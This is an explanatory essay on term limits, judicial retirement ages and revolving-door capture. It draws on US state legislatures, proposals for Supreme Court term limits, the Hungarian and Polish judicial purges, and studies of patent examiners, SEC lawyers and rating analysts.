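Suppose a governor requests $400 million for road repairs. A member who has worked on ten budgets may remember that the roads department got money for the same bridges four years ago. A new member has to ask someone who was there, such as the department, an analyst on the legislature's staff, a party leader or a lobbyist for the construction firms. Each of them can decide what to tell her, so the one she relies on gains influence over the budget.

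The shorter the limit, the less experience a chamber's members have. Suppose members may serve three two-year terms, everyone serves all three, and equal numbers arrive at each election. After each election, a third of the members are new, the average member has served two years, and the longest-serving have served four. If the limit is six terms instead, a sixth are new, the average member has served five years, and the longest-serving have served ten.

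Term limits also weaken bargains within the legislature. Party leaders often win votes for unpopular measures by promising something later, such as a committee chairmanship. That promise is worth less if the leader or the member will soon leave office, so leaders have less to offer members, even though they may know more than the members do.

### How sixteen states came to have limits

California, Colorado and Oklahoma adopted limits for state legislators in 1990, and 18 more states followed over the next ten years. Incumbents were winning re-election in overwhelming numbers despite public discontent, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Term Limits*, so reformers mostly took the question to a popular vote. Arkansas voters approved limits in 1992 with almost 60% in favour. Their measure also covered members of Congress, but the US Supreme Court struck that part down in 1995.

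Six states then lost their limits, the last in 2004, according to OpenStax's *State Legislative Term Limits*. Courts struck them down in Massachusetts, Washington, Oregon and Wyoming, mostly because the sponsors had passed an ordinary law where the state required a constitutional amendment. The legislatures of Idaho and Utah repealed theirs. Idaho's did so in 2002, even though voters had reaffirmed the limits in 1998 and the state's supreme court had upheld them, according to *State Legislative Term Limits*, a page by the campaign group U.S. Term Limits.

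Fifteen states had term limits for legislators when North Dakota became the sixteenth in 2022, and some textbooks still give the old figure. Ballotpedia's *Impact of term limits on state legislative elections in 2024* counts 2,069 seats under a limit, or 28% of all state legislative seats. In California, Michigan, Missouri, Nevada, North Dakota and Oklahoma, members who reach the limit can never return to the same chamber. In the other ten states, they can usually return after two years, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*.

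California and Michigan originally allowed legislators six years in the lower house and eight in the senate. California's voters replaced these limits in 2012 with a total of twelve years, which a member can spend in either chamber or divide between them, and Michigan's voters did much the same in 2022. Michigan's change doubled the maximum in the lower house but reduced the most that a newcomer can serve in the whole legislature from fourteen years to twelve. The Ballenger Report describes it as an extension to twelve years, which is right for someone who stays in the lower house but not for the combined maximum.

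Legislators have an interest in loosening their own term limits, and voters have sometimes agreed to it. In 2020, Arkansas voters approved a proposal from their legislature that lets members serve twelve years in a row and return after four years away. The vote was 55% to 45%, according to THV11's *Arkansas voters approve term limits, but reject changes to ballot issue process*. Nebraska voters rejected a third consecutive term by about four to one in the early count reported in NewsBreak's *Nebraska voters soundly reject proposal to extend legislative term limits*.

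The campaigners for North Dakota's term limits expected legislators to try to change them. Their amendment, which *Don't Forget How They Wanted To Violate The Constitution* reproduces, caps service at eight years in each chamber and forbids the legislature, whose members the cap removes, to propose changing it. Voters can still change the cap, but only through a citizens' petition. In 2025 the legislators nevertheless proposed allowing sixteen years in one chamber and repealing the ban on such proposals, as Prairie Public's *North Dakota Legislature to put three ballot measures to voters in 2026* (2025) reported. The state's supreme court unanimously ordered the measure off the ballot, according to the local blog post *North Dakota Supreme Court Blocks Legislative Attempt to Alter Term Limits* (2026).

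### Who says they gained influence

*The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) compares states with and without limits using the broadest early evidence, a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. Limits increased the power of governors and agencies over legislation and weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs. An earlier book, Carey, Niemi and Powell's *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, found a similar shift of power from party leaders to governors, and possibly to legislative staff.

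It is less clear whether term limits give lobbyists more influence. Lobbyists surveyed in five states with limits strongly agreed that influence had moved from the legislature to governors, agencies and interest groups. Carey and colleagues, summarising what legislators reported, list governors and agencies as gaining influence but do not list lobbyists.

Both surveys measure opinions, and the lobbyists' survey came early. Before the 2000 elections, only California and Maine had a chamber where limits had replaced nearly every member. Lobbyists elsewhere were describing legislatures that still had many long-serving members, or perhaps predicting what would happen when those members left. Many legislators also oppose limits, which gives them a reason to stress the drawbacks.

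### What donors did

Campaign donations give some evidence of how interest groups behave. In *Term Limits, Campaign Contributions, and the Distribution of Power in State Legislatures* (2006), Apollonio and La Raja assumed that donors give most to the legislators who can do most for them. They compared two elections in each of eight states. Term limits took effect between the two elections in Arizona, California, Florida and Maine, while Iowa, Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin had no limits in force. The table shows average donations to incumbents running again, in 2002 dollars per thousand residents of the district.

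| Recipient | States with limits, before | States with limits, after | Other states, earlier election | Other states, later election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | $2,646 | $1,196 | $1,420 | $2,516 |
| Committee chairs | $1,138 | $660 | $794 | $899 |
| Other members | $839 | $693 | $724 | $790 |

Before the limits, a party leader received more than three times as much in donations as an ordinary member. Afterwards, a leader received less than twice as much, while the gap widened in the other states. After allowing for other differences, Apollonio and La Raja estimated that limits cut donations to a lower-house member by $517 per thousand residents, or more than $200,000 for a member of the California Assembly.

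Donations to state senators did not clearly fall, likely because experienced members of the lower house move up when they reach their term limit. Of the 80 people in the California Assembly in 1990, 21 later won seats in the state senate, while only one senator moved to the Assembly. Limiting terms in each chamber can therefore leave the lower house full of beginners while the senate fills with experienced legislators.

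These results support the survey evidence that leaders lost power, but they don't show whether lobbyists lost it too. Donors may have given less because no member would stay long enough to be worth much to them, or because newcomers who needed their information would listen for less money. Apollonio and La Raja cite an earlier study of tobacco companies, which spent the same total after term limits but spread it over more legislators, so they had more people to deal with but also gained wider access.

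Research on the lobbying business gives better reason to think that some lobbyists lose from turnover. In *K Street on main*, Strickland and Crosson (2022) argue that lobbyists form lasting relationships with lawmakers where turnover is low. They link the long decline in turnover to the rise of lobbyists who work for several clients at once. Turnover breaks up those relationships and reduces what former members can earn as lobbyists.

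The evidence conflicts less if lobbyists get their influence from both friendship and information. A lobbyist who relies on a fifteen-year friendship with a committee chair loses most of his advantage when she leaves, but one who can explain the insurance code to forty new members may gain influence even if none of them knows him. The donation evidence and the lobbying research mostly concern personal access, whereas the lobbyists surveyed were judging the influence of interest groups as a whole.

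### Members in their last term

SIEPR's *State elections, policy choices, and accountability*, a policy brief by the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, warns that legislators who cannot run again may neglect their duties. Hall and a co-author had studied 14 states with term limits, using records of more than 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes. They compared each legislator's last permitted term with that legislator's earlier terms, adjusting for changes among colleagues in the same chamber. Studies of how governors and mayors behave in their last terms usually have to compare different people.

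In their last term, members missed about 12.7% of votes, compared with 10% otherwise, and sponsored about 6% fewer bills. Their score for committee work, with one point for an ordinary seat, two for a vice-chair and three for a chair, fell by about 8%. The overall decline was greater where the ban was for life and where legislators were better paid, as one would expect if the hope of re-election had motivated them.

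Party leaders hand out committee seats and may prefer to give them to members who will run again. A member who misses votes may be helping constituents in ways the records don't show.

The effect on a chamber's attendance is probably small. In 2024, term limits stopped 179 members from running again, in chambers with 1,284 seats up for election. If those members, about 14% of the total, each missed an extra 2.7% of votes, attendance would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. The loss of experience is likely to matter more because it affects every member.

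Members' voting hardly changed in their last term. Interest groups on subjects such as business, guns and labour unions rate legislators from 0 to 100, and most average ratings moved by less than a point. If members had been voting with these groups mainly to get help with re-election, their ratings should have fallen once they no longer needed it. This is mild evidence against that kind of capture. However, an average can hide members moving in opposite directions, and some may have kept voting with the groups because they hoped to work for them.

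Members seem to pay less attention to their districts under term limits. Aidt and Shvets (2011) found that legislators in seven states brought less state money home when they could not run again. In a survey by Carey and colleagues, members under limits also reported being less beholden to their districts and more attentive to other concerns. The researchers call this a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, who told his voters in 1774 that he owed them his judgement as well as his effort.

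Term limits may reduce wasteful local spending, because a legislator who no longer needs the district's votes has less reason to seek projects for it. In a state with 50 equal districts, a $10 million sports hall costs each district $200,000 in taxes. If the hall is worth $1 million to the people who live near it, their legislator can please them by getting it built, although the state as a whole loses $9 million.

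### Open seats and who fills them

Term limits do open up seats, as their supporters say. When California adopted its limits, 75% of the Assembly and 60% of the Senate had already served longer than the new rules would allow. Nationally, elections replaced more than half of state legislators on average in the 1930s but only about 24% by the 1980s, according to *Churn, Baby, Churn!* in *The Wilson Quarterly*. The article summarises *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (Moncrief, Niemi and Powell, 2004), which found that limits stopped this decline in the 1990s.

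An open seat also removes an incumbent's advantage. Meghan Friese, a nurse who voted for North Dakota's limits, told the Associated Press (*North Dakota voters OK term limits for governor, legislators*) that longtime incumbents were too hard to defeat and that "familiarity keeps them there". But a limit may make a sitting member safer until the last term. *Challenger Quality and the Incumbency Advantage* (Ban, Llaudet and Snyder, 2014) gives strong evidence that experienced challengers are strategic about when they run. A strong candidate who knows the seat will be open in two years may prefer to wait.

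Newcomers differ less from the people they replace than supporters of term limits had hoped. In a 2002 survey, Carey and colleagues found virtually no effect on the demographics or political views of the people who won office. Some later studies have linked limits to more polarised legislatures, an effect the survey may have been too early to detect. Many new senators have already served in the lower house, and a departing member's seat may go to a relative.

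Supporters also expect newcomers to be more independent. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limits, argues that newcomers ask officials tougher questions and that lobbyists can no longer rely on old friendships. The claim about friendships is consistent with Strickland and Crosson's argument. The claim about officials is harder to reconcile with the survey, in which agencies gained power, though newcomers may well ask tougher questions and still be unable to tell whether the answers are true.

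### Has entrenchment moved?

Term limits make individual legislators less entrenched, because even a member whom no challenger could beat has to leave the chamber. They also make it harder for a party leader to dominate for decades. The objection that the power legislators lose goes to people whom voters cannot remove is only partly true, because governors seem to have gained the most, and voters elect them. According to the Associated Press, 36 states also had term limits for their governors in 2022, before North Dakota joined them.

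The objection is stronger for agency officials. Most of them had secure jobs before legislators faced limits, so their tenure has not changed much, but the legislature now depends on them more. A budget director who is the only person able to explain the state's pension debts has become hard to remove, even if the law allows it. The objection is weaker for lobbyists, because turnover destroys the personal ties that make some of them hard to replace.

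Short limits are most likely to have this effect. Under a six-year limit, a member of the lower house must leave soon after she has learned enough to challenge an agency's figures. The twelve-year rule in California and Michigan still forces her to leave, but gives her time to use what she has learned. Legislatures can also hire more analysts. These would be unelected too, and some would outlast the members they advise, but the legislature can dismiss its own analysts more easily than the governor's.

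## Retirement ages and fixed terms for judges

Most constitutions make it hard to dismiss a judge. Judges decide whether the government has broken the law, and a judge who needed the government's approval to keep her job would have a reason to rule in its favour. The US Constitution therefore lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", in practice for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that periodic appointments would be "fatal to their necessary independence", because judges would try to please whoever could reappoint them.

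His argument is strongest against renewable terms. A judge who must leave at seventy, or after a single long term, cannot earn more time on the bench by pleasing anyone, though she may still hope for a government post afterwards.

### What life tenure leaves to chance

Some judges with life tenure stay after their abilities have declined. A retirement age prevents this, but it also removes judges who are still at their best. New York once required its judges to retire at sixty, a rule Hamilton disliked. In 1823 the rule forced out James Kent, who then wrote one of the most influential American legal treatises of the century.

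In 2014, 32 states and the District of Columbia had a mandatory retirement age for judges, usually between 70 and 75, according to the American Judicature Society's *Report of the Special Committee on the Mandatory Retirement Age* (2014). The US Supreme Court upheld Missouri's mandatory retirement age in 1991. Federal judges have no mandatory retirement age.

Life tenure also lets judges choose who will appoint their successors by retiring when a president they like is in office. The law professor Michael Dorf says in *Conservative Supreme Court justices in spotlight after Democratic landslide* that justices often weigh the politics of the president and the Senate but "do not like to broadcast that they do so". When Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, some Republicans urged Clarence Thomas, 78, and Samuel Alito, 76, to retire before the new senators took their seats in January. *What's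 next for Trump, Supreme Court after blue wave* reports that Alito had already said he would stay for the court's current term.

A justice who waits too long to retire leaves the choice of successor to chance. Stanton (2026), in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity*, gives two examples. When Antonin Scalia died in 2016, Senate Republicans refused to confirm Barack Obama's nominee because it was an election year, and Donald Trump filled the seat in 2017. When Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, Senate Republicans confirmed Trump's nominee before that year's election. If Ginsburg had died a year later, Joe Biden would have chosen the nominee.

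### What retirement ages did for state courts

Ash and MacLeod (2024), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved the Performance of US State Supreme Courts*, tested whether a retirement age improves a court's work. In 1947, 17 states had a retirement age for judges on their highest court, and by 1994 another 14 had adopted one, at 70, 72 or 75. They compared the work of each court that adopted one in the eight years before and after the reform, and used courts in other states to account for national trends. Citations to the two groups of courts had followed similar trends before the reforms, which makes the comparison fairly credible.

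In a 2022 manuscript, Ash and MacLeod measured a court's performance mainly by how often later judges cited its opinions with approval. These citations rose by about 24% after a reform, with estimates ranging from about 20% to 39% depending on what other factors the researchers allowed for. Citations from other states, whose courts do not have to follow the court's rulings, rose by about a fifth.

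Courts seem to have written more opinions and more useful ones, but how much each contributed is uncertain. The estimated increases were 3% to 11% in the number of opinions and 8% to 17% in citations per opinion, but only one of the three estimates for each measure was statistically significant. The number of cases did not rise, so a heavier caseload does not explain the extra opinions.

Replacing older judges with younger ones would account for only a third of the measured increase in citations. The reforms lowered the average age by about four years, and a judge's citations fall by about 1% with each year of age, which implies an increase of about 4%. Citations fall more steeply among the oldest judges, whom the reforms affected most, and allowing for this raises the figure to 8%.

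Part of the remainder may come from chief justices, who could invite retired judges back to hear some cases and presumably invited the best. Ash and MacLeod also found that judges who served both before and after a reform were cited more afterwards, which accounted for half to two-thirds of the total effect. They suggest that younger judges had been helping older colleagues with their work, or that courts had assigned every judge the same number of opinions and kept it low enough for the slowest.

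The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the statistical range for the total effect goes down to about 10%. States also chose when to adopt a retirement age, and other changes made at the same time could have affected their courts.

The study measures performance, not capture. A judge who always sided with the state's largest railway could still write clear opinions that other courts cited for decades. Replacing her with an honest but muddled judge would reduce capture, but other courts would probably cite the court's opinions less.

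### One seat every two years

The best-known proposal for the US Supreme Court would give each of its nine justices an 18-year term and fill one seat every two years, so every president would appoint two justices in a four-year term. Under life tenure, Jimmy Carter appointed none in his single term and Donald Trump appointed three in his first. A retirement age would not spread appointments evenly, because a president could still get three vacancies or none.

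If appointments came in the first and third years of each presidential term, a party starting with no justices would need to hold the White House into a ninth year to appoint a majority of five. Presidents would also have less reason to prefer young nominees, since a justice appointed at 45 would serve no longer than one appointed at 60.

Deaths and early resignations could still upset the schedule. Carolina Journal's *National Constitution group touts amendment for 18-year Supreme Court terms* describes a draft amendment by conservative, progressive and libertarian scholars that would let a replacement serve only the rest of the departed justice's term. A justice who resigned early would then let a friendly president fill the seat for only a few years, rather than for life as under the current rules.

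Some supporters of 18-year terms also expect them to reduce capture. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse argues that wealthy interests have captured the Court by deciding who gets appointed. Many people dispute this, but even if he is right, 18-year terms would not end the capture as long as the same interests advised the next president. That situation corresponds to a high value of q in the inspector model.

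### Can Congress do it without an amendment?

An amendment would be the safest way to set such terms, but it would need the same large majorities as a change to the presidential limit. IVN's *You Want Supreme Court Term Limits* notes that Congress has not passed an amendment since 1978. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Case for Supreme Court Term Limits* therefore favors an ordinary law.

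A law setting term limits for US Supreme Court justices would have to comply with the Constitution's guarantee of office during good behaviour. Under the leading bills, justices would stop hearing most cases after 18 years but keep their office and salary. They could sit on lower courts, or stand in when a colleague had a conflict of interest. Chacha, Bannon and Spaulding (2026), in *Constitutional Analysis of Proposals for Statutory Supreme Court Term Limits*, argue that this is constitutional because only the justice's duties change. They write for the Brennan Center, which campaigns for the reform. They point out that Congress has changed the Court's size six times and has power to regulate the appeals it hears. More than 60 legal scholars and retired judges have reached the same conclusion.

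Root (2026) replies in *SCOTUS Term Limits May Be a Good Idea* that life tenure has been the constitutional practice since ratification and that ending it requires an amendment. According to The Center Square, other critics say that taking away a justice's main work is an unconstitutional demotion. The justices would probably have to decide whether the law is constitutional, even though it would determine how long they kept their own power.

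An ordinary law would also be easy to change. A party that controlled Congress and the presidency could shorten the terms to 12 years when it wanted more appointments, or repeal them when the next vacancy would help its opponents. A constitutional amendment would protect the schedule much better.

### Where the proposal stands

In July 2026, Senator Whitehouse and three other Democratic senators reintroduced a bill to limit Supreme Court justices' terms. According to the Office of Senator Whitehouse's *Whitehouse, Booker, Blumenthal, Padilla Reintroduce Supreme Court Term Limits Bill* (2026), only the nine most recently appointed justices would hear appeals, which make up nearly all of the Court's work. Each new appointment would therefore move the longest-serving of the nine to lesser duties. The Senate would still have some control over timing, because the existing nine would keep hearing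 appeals if it confirmed nobody.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and CBS News' *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms* reported that they might revive those plans. But Trump would have little reason to sign a term limits bill, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto. The bill would take effect only at the start of the next presidential term after it became law, so if Trump's successor signed it in 2029, it would start in 2033, the date given in Supreme 13's *Supreme Court Term Limits Cannot Substitute for Court Expansion*. Supreme 13 wants to add four seats to the Court instead.

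The public is less divided than Congress. In a Marquette Law School poll from June 2026, which Chacha and colleagues cite, 73% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats favoured term limits for justices. Proposals differ on whether limits should cover sitting justices. Rajkovic (2026), in *Congressman Barrett Pushes Term Limits for Federal Judges*, describes a Republican amendment for 20-year terms that would apply only to new judges, so that no president would suddenly have many seats to fill. An amendment proposed in May 2026 would instead end the term of any justice who had served 18 years when the states ratified it, according to PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 174 (119th) Bill Overview*. Ratification in late 2026 would have removed Thomas, Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts, all appointed by Republican presidents.

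### Single terms in Europe

Many European countries have a separate constitutional court, which decides whether laws are constitutional, and give its judges a single long term.

| Court | Appointed judges | Length of term | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16 | 12 years, or until age 68 | Each house of parliament chooses half, by a two-thirds vote |
| Italy | 15 | 9 years | The president, parliament and the senior courts choose five each |
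| France | 9 | 9 years | The president and the heads of the two houses of parliament choose three each |
| US proposal | 9 | 18 years | The president, with the Senate's approval |

Germany let some of its constitutional judges seek re-election until 1970, then switched to single terms. This meets Hamilton's objection that judges who need reappointment may defer to whoever reappoints them. German judges must also be elected by a two-thirds vote, which usually forces rival parties to agree on candidates. In Italy, no single institution chooses a majority of the court's judges, so a party that wins a parliamentary majority cannot fill the court by itself. Both arrangements reduce the chance that successive judges will owe their seats to the same party. An 18-year term alone would not do this.

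Requiring broad agreement to appoint judges makes it easier to delay replacing them. The terms of four judges on Spain's Constitutional Court ended in December 2007, but they stayed until January 2011 because the parties in the Senate could not agree on successors. Letting judges stay until their successors take office keeps a court running, but it also gives a party that likes the current judges a reason to stall.

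### Hungary lowers the age to 62

Judges can stay too long, but a government can also use turnover to remove judges who obstruct it. In that case the government has control of timing, meaning it decides when turnover happens and to whom it applies.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to write a new constitution without the opposition. The constitution and the laws that followed it in 2011 lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Judges who were already 62 when the change took effect in January 2012 had to leave by the end of June, and those who turned 62 during the year by the end of December. Counts of the judges affected range from about 230 to 274, close to a tenth of the judiciary. Many were senior judges who ran courts or heard appeals.

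Parliament also gave the main role in choosing their successors to the head of a new judicial office, Tünde Handó, whom it had elected to a nine-year term. She was married to a leading Fidesz politician who had helped draft the constitution.

Hungary's government said it cut judges' retirement age to 62 to match the general pension age and make room for younger lawyers. In November 2012 the EU Court of Justice accepted that these aims could be legitimate but ruled that the cut was unlawful age discrimination, because it was too abrupt and made little sense when the general pension age was about to rise to 65. Hungary's Constitutional Court had struck down the rule in July, but the first group of judges had already left by then.

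A 2013 law set the retirement age at 65, phased in over about ten years, and let the judges return or take compensation. Most took compensation. Those who had run a court could get that position back only if it was still vacant, so the government kept many of the new appointments even though it had broken EU law. The ruling on age discrimination did not require it to reverse them.

### Poland lowers it to 65

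Poland's Law and Justice party used the same method on the Supreme Court. A law passed in December 2017 lowered the retirement age from 70 to 65, including for sitting judges. It affected 27 of the 72 judges, who were due to leave in July 2018. They included the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, although the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until 2020.

Judges who wanted to stay past 65 could ask Poland's president for permission. The law gave him no criteria, and nobody could challenge his decision in court. This may have been more dangerous than the lower retirement age, because a judge approaching 65 now had a reason to avoid angering the president. The number of seats on the court also rose from 93 to 120, and parliament had taken over choosing most members of the council that nominates judges.

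This time the EU Court acted before the government could fill the seats. In October 2018 the Court ordered Poland to let the judges return and to stop replacing them while the case continued. A Polish law reinstating them took effect in January 2019, and Gersdorf completed her term. In June 2019 the Court ruled that the lower age had violated judicial independence, because the government had applied it to serving judges without good reason and given the president too much discretion.

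In 2017 Poland had also cut the retirement age for judges in the ordinary courts from 67 to 60 for women and 65 for men, and let the justice minister decide who could stay longer. In November 2019, after Poland had amended the law, the Court ruled that the original law discriminated by sex and threatened judicial independence.

The early order affected the outcome most. Polish Supreme Court judges returned to seats that were still theirs, while many Hungarian judges had to choose between compensation and a lesser post.

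### A rule for safe turnover

The two cases suggest that judicial turnover is safe only if the rule sets the timing in advance, applies to future appointees and is outside the control of the people the judges check. Hungary's change failed mainly because it covered judges already in office, so the government knew whom it would remove and who would replace them. If it had applied only to judges appointed after 2012, it could not have emptied a seat for years. In Poland, the president could also decide case by case whether a judge could stay, so even a judge who had just turned 65 could not tell when she would have to leave.

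By this standard, the Republican amendment for new judges does well, and the Senate bill does worse because later Congresses could change the schedule. The bill's delayed start offers some protection, since senators voting for it cannot be sure which party will make the first appointments.

The American state reforms seem to be an exception to the rule that changes covering sitting judges damage courts. Many of them covered judges already in office, although some exempted them, and court performance still improved. Chief justices could also choose which retired judges to bring back, much as Poland's president could choose which judges stayed.

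But citations might not reveal that a governor had gained a few loyal judges, so the study cannot show that the courts stayed independent. The reforms were also less open to abuse, because they removed judges at 70 or later, when many would soon have left anyway, and another judge decided who came back. The case for covering only future appointees is therefore that nobody can reliably tell an honest reform from a purge in advance. Where the government lacks a majority large enough to control the replacements, a state might reasonably risk applying the change to sitting judges to get the benefits sooner.

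The rule is also not enough to keep a court independent. Judges on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal serve single nine-year terms, but in 2015 both main parties tried to fill seats they had no right to fill. The outgoing parliament elected five judges, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after its own term ended. Poland's president refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament elected five others. The Tribunal held that the outgoing parliament had validly elected the other three of its judges, but they never took their seats. The previous judges' terms had ended on schedule, and the dispute was over who could fill the vacancies. A government can also add seats to a court without shortening anyone's term.

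Another drawback of covering only future appointees is that it leaves the judges of an already captured court in place. The Polish government that replaced Law and Justice in December 2023 inherited more than 2,000 judges whom the politically controlled council had nominated. Lowering the retirement age again would remove many honest judges and miss most of the recent appointees, who tend to be younger. Reviewing those appointments one by one would be slower, but each judge could answer the case against her.

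## Jobs after office: how turnover can create capture

A judge on a single long term does not have to worry about reappointment, but she may still want a job when the term ends. A commissioner or mayor who reaches a term limit at fifty may want one too. The employers who would pay most for these officials' knowledge are often the ones they oversaw.

The risk of capture depends partly on the kind of turnover. A loan officer whose bank moves her to other clients keeps her job, so she does not need to look for a new employer. Term limits and single terms end the job, often in mid-career. A retirement age also ends it, but at an age when many people want to stop working anyway.

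### Payment, display and contacts

A later job can be a payment for leniency. Brezis and Weiss (1997) point out that a firm that cannot safely pay an open bribe can instead offer a regulator a job after she leaves office, at a higher wage than she could earn elsewhere. Nobody has to mention the favour, and taking the job is often legal.

The official has to trust the firm, though, because she does the favour while in office and has no power left by the time she wants her reward. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, examine how such deals can last. By openly hiring lenient regulators, a firm shows those still in office that it rewards leniency. It keeps its word to the official who has left because it wants to deal with her successors. Replacing officials faster does not break this kind of arrangement, since the firm remains and each departure gives it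 another chance to show that it keeps its word.

But a firm may also want to hire someone who is good at the work. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che 1995) uses an economic model to show that the prospect of such a job can improve regulation. A regulator who studies an industry to make herself employable also becomes better at overseeing it, and she may regulate more strictly to show firms how able she is. In the model, the government can even gain from tolerating some collusion, because a regulator who hopes to strike a private bargain with a firm has a reason to monitor it more closely, and the bargain may then fall through.

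Finally, a former official can sell her contacts. A company might pay her to call an old colleague who will take the call because it comes from her. She need not have done anything wrong in office, and any harm comes after she has left.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

Some of the best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave after a few years to join law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000. Each official letter lists both the examiner and the law firm, so each side knows who the other is.

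Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Within each technical speciality, the patent office assigns applications roughly at random, so examiners cannot favour a firm by picking out its easiest files. Examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, compared with an average grant rate of 63%. The lower figure adjusts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's usual success rate.

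An examiner might grant a firm more patents and apply for a job there simply because she thinks well of its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that had not hired the examiner but might have. Examiners who left were also more lenient, by 4 to 7 percentage points, towards other firms in their eventual employer's postal district. They favoured firms near the place they had studied, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. Leniency towards future employers was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents granted to a future employer also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests the inventions were weaker.

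Admiration for a particular firm would not easily explain all these results. But as Tabakovic and Wollmann stress, they do not prove that anyone made a deal, since an examiner may just avoid annoying a firm where she might apply for a job.

Examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7% of the applications, so the overall damage to the patent system was probably limited. But these examiners chose to leave. If a rule forced every examiner out after five years, many more would be deciding applications from firms they hoped to join.

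### Indian judges and government posts

Judges of India's Supreme Court must retire at 65, and many then hope for a government appointment to a tribunal or commission. In *Jobs for Justice(s)*, Aney, Dam and Ko (2021) studied the court's decisions from 1999 to 2014 in cases involving the government.

Judges retire at a fixed age regardless of when elections fall, so some retire with years left in the government's term and others just before an election, when the government has little time to reward them. The government is also more likely to reward a favourable ruling in an important case than in a trivial one. Aney and colleagues used both differences to measure how much a judge could gain by pleasing the government, and found that the prospect of a reward affected how judges decided. Judges who wrote judgments in the government's favour were also more likely to get prestigious posts afterwards.

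The appointments alone would be weak evidence, because a government might choose judges who honestly share its views. But those views should not depend on how soon after a judge's retirement the next election falls. Aney and colleagues conclude that the results suggest corruption, in the form of government influence over the court.

The government therefore had something to offer these judges even though it could not reappoint them, which is close to what Hamilton feared from periodic appointments.

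### When strictness gets the job

Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% had left for private law firms. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

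SEC lawyers who left were no more lenient on average, and those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher. Cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work had 28% higher damages than cases handled by those who joined the median firm. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also each about 7% more likely. Some signs of leniency appeared among lawyers based in Washington who later joined these specialist firms, and among those whose new firm already employed many former SEC staff.

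This is reasonable evidence that lawyers did not go easy on companies once a case had begun. However, the easiest favour to hide is not bringing a case at all, and the SEC does not name the companies it investigated and let go. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped. A lawyer who wanted to help in these cases would have had to choose milder charges, but outcomes were much the same as in others.

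According to an article in ProMarket, an online publication on business and politics, former SEC lawyers do not move to firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, although the work needs similar skills and can pay just as well. This is puzzling if law firms mainly want people who are good at proving fraud. Perhaps defence firms have more use for someone who knows how the SEC chooses and settles its cases, a real skill that a lawyer can gain there without having been strict.

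Bank regulation gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 CVs of past and present US bank regulators from a professional networking site. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks hired regulators as a reward for leniency. Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. This may create a different problem, because regulators would gain from making the rules needlessly complicated.

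The researchers admit that the test is rather naive. When enforcement is strict, banks need more people who understand it, but they may still prefer to hire the regulators who went easiest on them. In a footnote, Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Cohen, which found that members of the US Federal Communications Commission who later worked in the industry had shifted their votes towards it in their final year in office, when a departing official would be looking for work.

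### One employer or many

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and investment banks often hire the agencies' analysts. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 24,406 ratings that 245 Moody's analysts gave to complex securities between 2000 and 2009, and found both leniency and greater effort. She measured the accuracy of each rating by how much a separate team at Moody's later had to correct it.

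Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average, which puts them roughly in the top sixth, were 5.5 percentage points more likely to join a leading bank, an increase of 78% over the usual rate. Good analysts may get more offers anyway, so Kempf also followed the same analysts as their prospects changed, for example when banks suddenly started hiring. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of being hired made their ratings 38% to 44% more accurate. But analysts who had been optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, although general optimism did not help.

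In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and also found that, before changing jobs, analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The two incentives can coexist because accuracy appeals to every employer, while a favour appeals only to the bank that receives it. Suppose a reputation for good work raises an analyst's chance of an offer from each bank by 2 percentage points, and a favour to one bank raises her chance there by 15. If ten banks are hiring, good work brings her an average of 0.2 extra offers, compared with 0.15 from the favour. If only three are hiring, good work brings 0.06, while the favour still brings 0.15. On this reasoning, officials who oversee a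 few large companies are more likely to become lenient than those who oversee hundreds of small ones.

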